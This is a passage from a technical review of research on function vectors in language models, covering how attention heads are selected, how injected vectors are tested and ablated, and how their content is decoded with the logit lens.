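Most of the cost of AIE comes from testing heads one at a time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the answer's probability would change with a small change in each entry of a head's output. Multiplying that rate by the change that patching would have made gives the estimate:

CIE(aₗⱼ | p̃) ≈ (āₗⱼ − aₗⱼ(p̃)) · ∂f(p̃)[y]/∂aₗⱼ

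One forward pass and one backward pass produce the gradients for every head. The gradient-based estimate of each head's effect assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly, which is only roughly true for a large change. According to *HydraHead*, the estimate is accurate enough to rank heads but not to measure the absolute size of their effects.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) checked the estimate against exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B, on a task of continuing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA. The estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.983, and 19 of the top 20 heads were the same. The warning about absolute sizes still applies, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were too large by the same factor. The check covers one task in one model, but it suggests that experimenters can find nearly the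 same heads as AIE with a small fraction of the computation.

#### Tracing the answer back to the instruction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also needs only one backward pass, but it measures something else. It starts from the model's output and distributes its value backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. Researchers first developed it to show which pixels an image classifier relied on. As *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains in adapting it to transformers, the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next:

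Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

where R⁽ˡ⁾ is the relevance of a unit in layer l, and each sum runs over all the units in that layer.

Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, to select heads for instructions. Ordinary gradients become noisy where a transformer rescales its vectors or multiplies two computed quantities. AttnLRP treats the rescaling factor as a constant and halves the gradient at a multiplication so that the two quantities share the relevance.

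Their score depends on which words of the instruction define the task. In "Predict the country of the capital city", the defining word is "country". For each head, they trace relevance from the right answer back to the attention that the last token pays to each defining word. They then add up the positive values:

ρ = Σ max(R(Aⱼ), 0), summed over the defining words j

Here Aⱼ is the head's attention weight from the last token to word j, and R(Aⱼ) is its relevance to the answer.

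Pham and colleagues marked the defining words by hand, deleting words from each instruction until any further deletion would have left the task undefined. The method therefore uses human knowledge about the task that AIE doesn't need. It also works only for tasks that have such words, and they left out three alphabetical-order tasks because they could not define the words properly. They describe finding the words automatically as an open problem.

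LRP is much faster than AIE. On one graphics card, AIE processed between 1.6 and 4.6 prompts per minute in three models of three to eight billion parameters, while LRP processed between 1,168 and 1,542. The speed-up ranged from 337 to 803 times and averaged about 511, excluding the time spent marking words. Like LRP, attribution patching saves time by replacing one run per head with a single backward pass, but it doesn't require marking words.

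When all tasks shared one set of 20 heads, vectors from LRP heads were more accurate than those from AIE heads in all three models, by up to 19.4 percentage points. Of the shared sets, only the LRP heads could meaningfully reproduce tasks that involved capitalisation or translation. When each task had its own set of heads, the two methods had similar accuracy.

Pham and colleagues suggest that LRP does better because it captures interactions between components, whereas patching tests each head in isolation. But that should also help when each task has its own heads, and in that case using LRP instead of patching made little difference. The main problem seems to be averaging AIE over tasks, possibly because AIE averages raw changes in probability, so tasks on which single heads cause large changes have more influence on the shared set. Rescaling the effects within each task before averaging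 would be a simple test of this.

The two methods identified mostly different heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that both identified were all in the middle layers, while the others could be at quite different depths.

### Looking for unusual output

Adler and colleagues do without shuffled prompts altogether. They compare a head's output on prompts for the task with what the same head would be expected to write in ordinary text. Their prompts end in a colon, so the comparison is with the head's typical output at a colon:

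rₗⱼ = āₗⱼ − ẑₗⱼ

To obtain the expected output ẑ, they use a large sample of web text to measure how much attention a colon pays on average to each type of token, and what the head takes from a typical token of that type. If Pₖ is the average attention to token type k, cₖ is that type's average representation, and v is the function that gives the vector a head takes from a position, then

ẑ = Σ Pₖ v(cₖ), summed over the token types k

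Adler and colleagues call this the mean field, after the physics practice of replacing many individual interactions with their average. They rank the heads by the length of r and keep the top ten. They also build a vector from r instead of the raw average ā.

A single forward pass per prompt gives the outputs of all the heads, so the method needs no patched runs. The experimenter needs the statistics from the web text first, but can reuse them for every task. For GPT-J, Adler and colleagues took a shortcut and averaged each head's output over 241 colons in web text.

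A head with an unusual output might be responding to the list-like layout of the prompts, for example, rather than encoding the task. AIE is better for finding the heads that do encode it, because it measures each head's effect on the right answer.

Adler and colleagues tested each way of choosing heads with each way of building the vector. For each of six tasks, they extracted the vectors from 20 pairs and tested them on 40 others, repeating this with three different splits. The table shows the share of zero-shot queries that Gemma-2 2B answered correctly with each vector.

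| Task | AIE heads, raw average | AIE heads, departure r | Mean-field heads, raw average | Mean-field heads, departure r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

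Averaged over the six tasks, the AIE method with raw averages scores 0.38 and the full mean-field method scores 0.39, but the two differ greatly on individual tasks. The mean-field heads fail almost completely on capitals and currencies, and the AIE heads do badly on translation. The choice of injection layer is not the main reason for the mean-field failures, because those heads reached only about 0.20 on capitals and 0.00 on currencies even when the researchers added each head's output at its own layer.

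The best average in the table, 0.58, comes from combining the methods by choosing heads by AIE and building the vector from the differences between their actual and expected outputs. Subtracting the expected output may remove material unrelated to the task, such as whatever a head usually outputs at a colon. With mean-field heads, though, the subtraction slightly lowered the average, so it doesn't always help.

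Adler and colleagues also tested whether the subtraction helps in choosing the heads. When they ranked heads by the size of their raw output instead, accuracy on capitals fell to zero. This is weak evidence for the subtraction, given how poorly the mean-field heads do on capitals in the table.

In GPT-J the methods were much closer. The mean-field ranking picked seven of the ten published AIE heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for the past tense. On each task, all four combinations of heads and vectors had accuracies within 0.03 of one another, at about 0.85 for antonyms, 0.76 for capitals and 0.97–1.00 for the past tense.

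### Why different heads can work about equally well

Random sets of ten heads in GPT-J reached an accuracy of only 0.00–0.01, so the choice of heads for the vector matters. But more than one choice evidently works well, and the experiments so far are compatible with several explanations.

The least surprising explanation is that the sets share a few important heads. In GPT-J, the four to seven heads that both methods picked could account for most of the accuracy. Building one vector from the shared heads and another from the rest would test this.

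This is less likely in Gemma-2 2B, where the two methods shared only two or three heads per task. The mean-field heads are mainly in layers 6 to 9, and the AIE heads in layers 12 to 15. The later heads may build on the earlier heads' output, in which case the two vectors would start the same process at different points. If so, injecting the early heads' vector should push the later heads' outputs toward their usual averages for the task.

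The model may also contain several copies of the same information. *HydraHead* describes how "backup" heads can take over when an experimenter disables another head, which makes the disabled head look less important than it is. AIE doesn't disable heads, but it can also underestimate their importance. If two heads each supply half of what the later layers need, overwriting either one in a shuffled run might do nothing, and both would score near zero even though the sum of their outputs would work. A method that isn't limited to testing one head at a time could find such a pair, and so select a different set of heads.

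Davidson and colleagues found little overlap between the heads for examples and the heads for instructions, and took this as a sign that the two kinds of prompt produce different representations. Their comparison was fair because they used AIE for both. But Pham and colleagues found mostly different heads for the same instructions just by changing the selection method, and accuracy was similar across methods when each task had its own set of heads. A small overlap can therefore arise even when the task and the kind of prompt are the same, which makes it weaker evidence that the representations differ.

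The top AIE heads may also not be the only ones that represent the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified another group in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, called lexical task heads, that also produce task representations. These heads are largely separate from the top 20 function-vector heads, as are the heads that Opiełka and colleagues chose by representational similarity. High accuracy after injection shows that a set of heads can supply the task to the model, but an experimenter has to remove those heads to test whether the model relies on them when it learns from examples.

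## Testing the vector by adding it and by removing its heads

An AIE score measures only the effect of a single head, so the summed vector and the set of heads behind it need separate tests. Adding the vector on a prompt without useful examples tests whether it is sufficient to make the model perform the task. Disabling the heads on a prompt with good examples tests whether they are necessary. Heads can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, if a model holds two copies of the task information, adding either copy will work, but removing only one will do little harm.

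### Adding the vector

Todd and colleagues add the vector once, to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way up the network:

hₗ := hₗ + vₜ

The test adds the vector at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The rest of the run proceeds as usual. The model's answer counts as correct if the model ranks the first token of the right answer above every other token in the vocabulary.

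The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, the past tense and plurals.

| Model | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with FV | Shuffled examples, no vector | Shuffled examples, with FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

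The test set contains only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so GPT-J's score of 57.5% means that the vector restores a little over half of what the examples provide.

Shuffled prompts are an easier test than zero-shot prompts because they already reveal part of the task. In GPT-J, even the layer-average vector reached 79.5% on shuffled prompts, compared with 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. A method that does well only on shuffled prompts may therefore contribute much less than its score suggests.

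Todd and colleagues also tested 34 other tasks. Zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B, somewhat below the six-task averages. Accuracy varied widely between tasks, from 19.7% for the past tense to 83.2% for capital cities in one set of zero-shot runs on GPT-J. The vector had almost no effect on four other tasks: changing a first letter to lower case, giving a synonym, naming an athlete's sport and judging the sentiment of a review.

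Some of the errors are close to correct. Pham and colleagues examined all 41 wrong answers that one of their vectors produced on antonyms. In 17 cases the model gave a synonym of the listed answer, such as "disorder" instead of "chaos" as the opposite of "order". In nine more it gave a fragment that could begin a valid antonym, such as "un" for "separation", where the listed answer was "union". Counting these 26 answers as correct would raise accuracy to 0.96. This count is generous, since it accepts "not" as the start of an opposite for "fit", but it shows that strict scoring can understate a vector's effect on tasks with several valid answers.

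### Other layouts and ordinary sentences

If a vector worked only in the prompt layout it was extracted from, it might represent that layout as much as the task. On the 20 alternative templates, adding Todd and colleagues' vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% on shuffled prompts and from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts.

They also tried five ordinary sentence openings, such as "The word 'x', means". For these, they added the vector at the last token of the opening and at every generated token. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared in the first five generated tokens. The ranges below run from the worst opening to the best.

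| Task | GPT-J alone | With the task's FV |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.0–2.7% | 46.0–67.7% |
| Capitalisation | 3.7–12.5% | 76.1–97.8% |
| Plurals | 0.0–0.3% | 36.0–82.9% |
| Past tense | 0.0–0.7% | 16.1–67.2% |
| English to French | 0.0–0.3% | 19.0–51.2% |

The opening "When I think of x, I usually" scored lowest on every task except antonyms. It needs a verb before the answer, as in "I usually think of", which uses up part of the five-token allowance.

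The antonym vector can override even an explicit cue in the text. With the vector added, GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 52.7% of the time, giving "heal" for "injure" and "correct" for "erroneous".

These scores can't be compared with the zero-shot ones because both the injection and the scoring differ. The past-tense vector reached 19.7% on zero-shot prompts and 49–67% with four of the five openings, but this doesn't mean that it works better in ordinary sentences. Repeated injection can also affect the text after the answer. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued in French.

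Brumley and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Function vectors were less accurate on ordinary text than on prompts like those used for extraction, but still did considerably better than no vector on all four tasks with precise answers.

### Choosing the layer, scale and number of injections

Adding the vector a third of the way through the network is a reasonable starting point, but the best layer depends on the model and the task. Accuracy usually falls sharply when the vector is added toward the end of the network.

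**Scale.** Many studies multiply the vector by a factor α before adding it, so that the state becomes hₗ + αvₜ. Todd and colleagues use α = 1. Wang and colleagues searched much wider ranges in some models:

| Model | Scaling factors searched | Layers searched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1–25 | 0–9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1–30 | 0–13 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1–30 | 0–15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1–4 | 0–5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5–4 | 0–19 |
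| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1–24 | 0–22 |

These are the limits of the search, not the best values, but they show how far a suitable factor might be from 1. The effect of an added vector depends partly on its length relative to the hidden state, and that ratio can differ greatly between models. A vector that fails at α = 1 may contain the right information but be too short to have much effect.

**Tuning on the test items.** Wang and colleagues choose the best layer and scaling factor on the same prompts they use to report accuracy, which inflates the score. Suppose a vector's true accuracy is 50% at each of 40 settings, and each score comes from 100 test prompts. Each score then has a standard error of five percentage points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the 40 scores would average about 61%. Neighbouring settings tend to make the same errors, so the real inflation is usually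 smaller. It shrinks with the number of prompts and grows with the number of settings, which favours methods that have more settings to try. Choosing the layer and scaling factor on one set of queries and reporting accuracy on another avoids this inflation.

**One injection or one per head.** Instead of adding all the head outputs together at one layer, an experimenter can add each one at the layer it came from. At layer k, the update is then

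hₖ := hₖ + Σ āₖⱼ, summed over the selected heads in layer k

Todd and colleagues found that the two methods had about the same peak accuracy in GPT-J. Adding each output at its own layer was worse on English-to-French translation and better on the past-tense task.

Pham and colleagues found a clearer advantage for separate injection. They extracted vectors from instructions in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Separate injection was more accurate in every model and with both of their methods for choosing heads, by up to 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had first searched for the best layer for the single injection, so the comparison was fair. Separate injection needs no such search, which removes one opportunity for tuning on the test items.

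The two results may differ because nine of GPT-J's ten heads are in layers 8 to 15, so a single injection doesn't move their outputs very far. The heads Pham and colleagues found for instructions can be much further apart in depth. Moving a late head's output to an early layer puts it through computations it normally bypasses, and moving an early head's output to a late layer skips computations that normally use it.

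Adding the entire vector at several layers is a more forceful intervention. Brumley and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on tasks with precise answers, and that the text began to lose fluency when they used more than two layers. But adding the vector at two middle layers improved performance on detoxification and changing sentiment by up to 21.36%.

### Controls

GPT-J rarely answers zero-shot queries correctly, often because it repeats the input. Almost any disturbance might stop the repetition, so an experimenter who adds a vector needs to show that the improvement comes from that particular vector.

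A random vector of the same length is the simplest control, but it is easy to outperform. GPT-J's hidden state has 4,096 entries, and in a space that large a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a cosine similarity typically around 0.016 in absolute value. A random vector may therefore have almost no component along any direction that affects the later layers.

Vectors built from randomly chosen heads are a better control, since they consist of outputs the model produces. Yin and Steinhardt included this comparison when they tested function vectors on shuffled prompts. Random heads may have smaller outputs than the selected ones, so the control vector is worth scaling to the length of the function vector.

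Another task's vector is a stricter control. It comes from the same heads and has a realistic length, but it should make the model do the other task. Todd and colleagues extracted one vector for giving the next item in a sequence and another for giving the previous item, and added each at layer 9 of GPT-J. Some of the answers were:

| Query | GPT-J alone | With the next-item vector | With the previous-item vector |
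|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| December | December | January | November |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |
| 21 | I don't know | 22 | 20 |

The prompts in each row are identical and the two tasks have the same possible answers. A vector that only made the model more likely to name a day or a month could not produce this pattern. In the "seven" row, GPT-J gives the next number even without an added vector, which shows why the baseline matters. These are selected examples, so a full control would report how often each vector produces each task's answer.

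When an experiment combines two vectors, the combined vector is longer, and the extra length alone could change the effect. A suitable control is to double one of the vectors, as Davidson and colleagues did. The same problem arises whenever one method gives longer vectors than another, for instance because it includes more heads. Testing both methods over the same range of lengths would show whether the vectors' content makes a difference.

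### Where adding the vector fails

Todd and colleagues' main results come from a few models, and the method is much less reliable across a wider range. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and Hendel-style task vectors in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tried every layer and, for function vectors, also varied the vector's scale. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

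They conclude that these methods rest on flawed assumptions about how far internal mechanisms generalise from one model to another. For function vectors, the assumption is that a handful of attention heads carries the task. The choice of tasks may account for some of the failures. Eight of the 11 tasks were translations between English and French, Spanish, German or Italian, and translation was already a weak point in the original work. In GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, the English-to-French vector raised accuracy from a very low baseline, but it stayed low. It is harder to explain the variation between models on the same tasks by the choice of tasks.

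Yin and Steinhardt also found an exception in Pythia 2.8B. Adding function vectors to shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in most of their 12 models, but not in this one. They suggest that its heads may be too narrow, since each computes a vector of 80 numbers, compared with 128 in other models of similar size. They regard the evidence for this as preliminary, and with only one exception, the effect of head width can't be separated from that of other differences between the models.

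#### Predicting which tasks will fail

The head scores give some indication of whether a function vector will work. Brumley and colleagues summed the causal effects of the top 20 heads for each task and found that the total correlated strongly with how well the function vector worked. The total was high for the capital-cities task and low for detoxification. If no small group of heads has much effect on the answer, adding the sum of their outputs is unlikely to make the model perform the task.

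*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested another kind of steering vector, built from differences between activations on contrasting prompts. Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, so their agreement may be another indicator of how well a vector will work. All seven types of prompt had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and often went the wrong way. The same could happen with function vectors without showing in the average accuracy. The usual filter doesn't exclude queries the model can answer without help, so an experimenter can count how many of those answers become wrong after injection.

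#### Negation

Yanaka and Yamamoto report a case where the vector fails on something the model can do from examples. They used sentences from product and service reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negating word, here "not", and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The table shows each model's accuracy with ten examples and no vector.

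| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% |

Like Todd and colleagues, they then tested the vectors only on items the model had got right. For the negating word, the best vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For scope, accuracy was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the answer format and the kind of vector. When given examples, Qwen3-4B copied the scope correctly more often than it found the negating word, but the vectors restored much less of its ability to copy the scope.

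One explanation they offer is that extracting several words is hard to convey in a vector. But the vectors also did poorly at giving only the last word of the scope, so the length of the answer can't be the whole problem. Their other explanation is that the models have trouble forming a concept of scope from the examples. The success with negating words may not involve much understanding of negation either, since a simple baseline scored 64.7% on that task, slightly more than either model.

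### Training a vector instead of extracting it

An extracted vector may fail because the extraction lost or distorted the task information, or because no single added vector can make the model perform the task. Training a vector directly can help distinguish these cases.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, keep the model's weights fixed and train only the vector θ that they add to the hidden state. Gradient descent adjusts θ to minimise

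−log p(y | x, θ)

where x is a zero-shot query and y its correct answer. No examples are needed in the prompt, but the method does need labelled answers for training.

They compared trained vectors with function vectors and a variant of Hendel's task vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. The seven datasets covered antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities and four kinds of text classification. On average, the trained vector was more accurate than both extracted vectors at every layer. In the early layers, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning with eight examples, which was slightly below 80%. It also retained useful accuracy in late layers, where the extracted vectors did very badly.

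The trained vectors were more flexible in other ways. They worked at both the fourth and last tokens of the prompt, and adding them to prompts with good examples improved accuracy further. Training several vectors for different positions or layers also helped, but doing both at once reduced accuracy, apparently because of overfitting on the simplest tasks.

Yang and colleagues compared a single trained vector with two small-scale fine-tuning methods on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The vector reached 92.89% accuracy. LoRA, which learns a small change to the model's weights, reached 91.63% with twice as many trained parameters. Prefix tuning, which learns extra inputs to the attention heads, reached 85.67% with the same number.

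On these tasks, then, adding one vector can work as well as giving the model a full set of examples, and function vectors are less accurate because of how experimenters obtain them. The late-layer results also show that the remaining layers can use an added vector if it is the right one, so function vectors must fail at late layers for some other reason. A vector that works at a late layer may be quite different from one that works at an early layer, since the model has few layers left to turn it into an answer.

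But a trained vector is poor evidence about what the model does by itself. Gradient descent can produce any vector that gives the right answers, including one that would never arise in an ordinary run. The vector can also encode facts about the training set, such as which label is more common. A function vector is made from outputs that the heads produce when the model reads examples, so its success is better evidence about in-context learning. The trained vector is most useful as an estimate of how much a single injection could achieve. Applying it to the negation tasks would help show whether scope is hard to extract or hard to express as one vector.

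### Removing the heads

To test whether the model relies on the chosen heads, an experimenter disables them, runs the model on prompts with good examples, and measures how much accuracy drops.

Yin and Steinhardt disable a head by mean ablation, which replaces its output with its average over their task dataset. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but it can give later layers input they rarely receive and so lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the task. Their conclusions held when they instead used zeros or the output of another randomly chosen head.

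Mean ablation works only if the average covers many different tasks. An average over prompts for a single task would retain information about that task, since a function vector is a sum of such averages. Replacing the heads' outputs with single-task averages could therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged even if the heads were essential.

#### Function-vector heads against induction heads

Induction heads were the leading explanation of in-context learning before function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models by removing the highest-scoring heads of each type, from 1% to 20% of all heads in the model. They also removed random heads for comparison. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

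Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and the two curves converged as the number of removed heads grew.

This first comparison is flawed because the two scores are correlated, so removing many heads with high induction scores also removes some important function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, removing induction heads but sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then removing function-vector heads but sparing the top 2% of induction heads.

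In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt performance a lot. The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types of head had similar effects, which may be one reason earlier work on small models gave induction heads so much credit.

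Yin and Steinhardt say a difference in measurement matters even more. Some influential earlier work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a sign of how well it uses the preceding context, rather than measuring accuracy on tasks. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed in larger ones. Induction heads may therefore help a model continue a long text without being essential for learning a task from ten examples.

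The exclusions make this good evidence that in-context learning depends on the function-vector heads, but it is weaker evidence about what the heads contribute. They might also help the model read the query or follow the layout, and removing them would disrupt that too. A more specific test would remove the heads and then add the function vector. If accuracy recovered, it had probably fallen because the model lost the task information.

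#### How the heads develop in training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and strengthened quickly, then their scores levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared and continued to improve throughout training.

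The early rise in accuracy can't depend on function-vector heads if they emerge only at step 16,000. Induction heads may therefore matter early in training and stop mattering once another mechanism develops. This would fit the fact that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt consider another interpretation, in which the heads that seem to change type keep the induction mechanism and combine it with a new one, so their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided between more purposes. But if function-vector heads needed induction to work, removing those with low induction scores should have little effect, and it caused a large loss of accuracy. The other interpretation, that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, also doesn't fully explain the results, because some function-vector heads never had high induction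 scores. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Recognising the task and choosing the answer

The heads that matter for in-context learning may serve different functions. Researchers often divide in-context learning into task recognition, which identifies the possible answers, and task learning, which matches each input to its answer. In sentiment analysis, task recognition narrows the next word to "positive" or "negative", and task learning selects the one that fits the input.

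Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the heads responsible for each part. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with a vector for that token, called its unembedding vector. The vectors for the labels in the examples span a small subspace. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output a that lies in this subspace:

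TR = ‖P a‖

where P is the projection onto the subspace. The learning score measures how much the head favours the correct label y over each wrong label y′, relative to the recognition score:

TL = average over y′ of a · (u_y − u_y′) / ‖P a‖

where u is a label's unembedding vector.

Suppose the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is "positive". A head with output (3, 3, 1) has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with output (1, −1, 4) has a recognition score of about 1.4. Its learning score is also about 1.4, because the part of its output inside the subspace favours the correct label.

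The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and seven text-classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt. Heads with high recognition scores overlapped much more with induction heads than with learning heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognition but around the middle for learning, where randomly chosen heads would rank. The learning heads attended more to the query, as choosing an answer for it would require.

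Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute mainly by identifying the possible labels. They argue that vectors built from recognition heads work on zero-shot prompts because the hidden state there is poorly aligned with the label subspace, and the added vector corrects this.

That explanation fits classification better than the tasks in Todd and colleagues' main tests. Shuffled prompts already contain many possible answers, yet adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on them from 39.1% to 90.8%. The next-item and previous-item vectors also produced different answers from the same set of options. In these cases, the vector must encode the relation as well as the kind of answer.

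A function vector probably can't replace a learning head in classification, though. Such a head pushes the model toward "positive" for some queries and "negative" for others, so averaging its output over a balanced set of prompts would cancel most of its effect. The average would still carry the information that the answer is one of the two labels, but not how to choose between them. This may be why the sentiment vector had so little effect in GPT-J.

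Yang and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, but the two sets of heads had few or no members in common, and only their scores were correlated. Yin and Steinhardt's removal experiments also make it harder to attribute label recognition to induction heads alone. If larger models lose little accuracy without induction heads, other heads, probably including the function-vector heads, must also be able to identify the possible answers.

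## Reading what the vector contains

A vector that makes a model name capital cities could contain the answers, the kind of answer (a city), or an instruction to find the capital of the country in the prompt. Injection has already ruled out the answers, since one vector works for every query, and the tests of the next-item and previous-item vectors showed that the vector must contain more than the kind of answer. These conclusions are based on the model's behaviour. Researchers have also tried to read the content directly by turning the vector into words.

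### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the model's last step, in which it scores every possible next token, and applies it to a vector from any point in the model:

scores = LayerNorm(h) W + b

LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. W holds the unembedding vectors, and b is a fixed adjustment for each token. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of tokens. The method needs no training. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist published it in 2020.

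Suppose the vector is (2, 1) and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (1, 1) for "cats" and (0, −1) for "the". Without the normalisation and b, the scores are 2, 3 and −1, so the lens ranks "cats" first.

The logit lens shows what the model would predict from a hidden state if it skipped the remaining layers. When applied to a function vector, it shows which words the vector would promote by itself at the end of the network. It can't show how later layers respond to the vector, which has almost no effect without them.

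Todd and colleagues decoded GPT-J's function vectors this way. The top five tokens for their six main tasks were:

| Task | Top decoded tokens |
|---|---|
| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Capital cities | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Capitalisation | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
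| English to French | "masc", "embr", "è" and stray symbols |

Most of these vectors decode to the kind of answer the task requires. The antonym vector instead decodes to words connected with opposition, which are closer to a description of the task, and the translation vector decodes to nonsense.

A vector's readability is a poor predictor of how well it works. The sentiment vector decodes to "positive" and "negative", and the vector for athletes' sports decodes to "basketball", "football" and "soccer". Yet these were two of the four vectors that had almost no effect on GPT-J, while the unreadable translation vector raised zero-shot accuracy to 44.7%.

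### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If a function vector worked by promoting the words it decodes to, any other vector that decoded to the same words should work too. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing such vectors. They took the probabilities that the lens gives for a function vector, kept the top k words, and searched for a new vector v̂ that decodes to the same distribution:

v̂ = the v that minimises CE(Qₖ, D(v))

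D(v) is the distribution that v decodes to, Qₖ is the target, and CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. They then injected v̂ into zero-shot prompts. The matches were close, but the accuracies were not:

| Task | Original vector | Matches the top 100 words | Matches all 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
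| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four of the six tasks, a vector with the right top 100 words performed about as badly as no vector. Capital cities was the only task on which matching more words made performance worse. The two capital-city results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 percentage points, so the drop may be noise.

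Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector carries information beyond its output vocabulary. The evidence supports this well for the top words, but the last column doesn't show that anything is missing from the full list. GPT-J's hidden state has 4,096 entries and the lens turns them into about 50,000 scores, so an exact match on every score would normally fix the vector's direction. The rebuilt vectors can still perform worse than the originals for two reasons. Cross-entropy gives little weight to improbable words, so their scores may be wrong, and the normalisation removes the vector's length, which the search doesn't restore. The translation vector fits this account. Its top words are nonsense, but matching the whole list recovers nearly all of its accuracy, so the useful information must be spread over thousands of lower-ranked words.

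#### What the vector promotes during a run

The words that the vector makes more likely in an actual run differ considerably from the words it decodes to. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the query "South Africa" and added the capital-city vector, the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, which is about a hundredfold increase in probability if the logarithms are natural. "London", one of the vector's own decoded words, rose by only 1.3. The other large increases were for the beginnings of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley. The vector therefore raised the probability of cities in the right country, especially the capital, much more than that of capitals in general.

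The same happened with translation. GPT-J mistranslated "wolf" even with the vector, but the log-probability of "lou", the start of "loup", rose by 6.3. These are only a handful of examples, but like the reconstruction test, they indicate that most of the effect comes from what the later layers compute from the vector and the query together.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

An instruction such as "Give the capital of the last country in the list" specifies both which word to use and what to do with it. If a function vector represents these two parts separately, an experimenter should be able to combine parts from different tasks.

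Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy repeats the first item (Italy), Last-Copy repeats the last (France), and First-Capital gives the capital of the first (Rome). From these three vectors they calculated a fourth, which should give Paris:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

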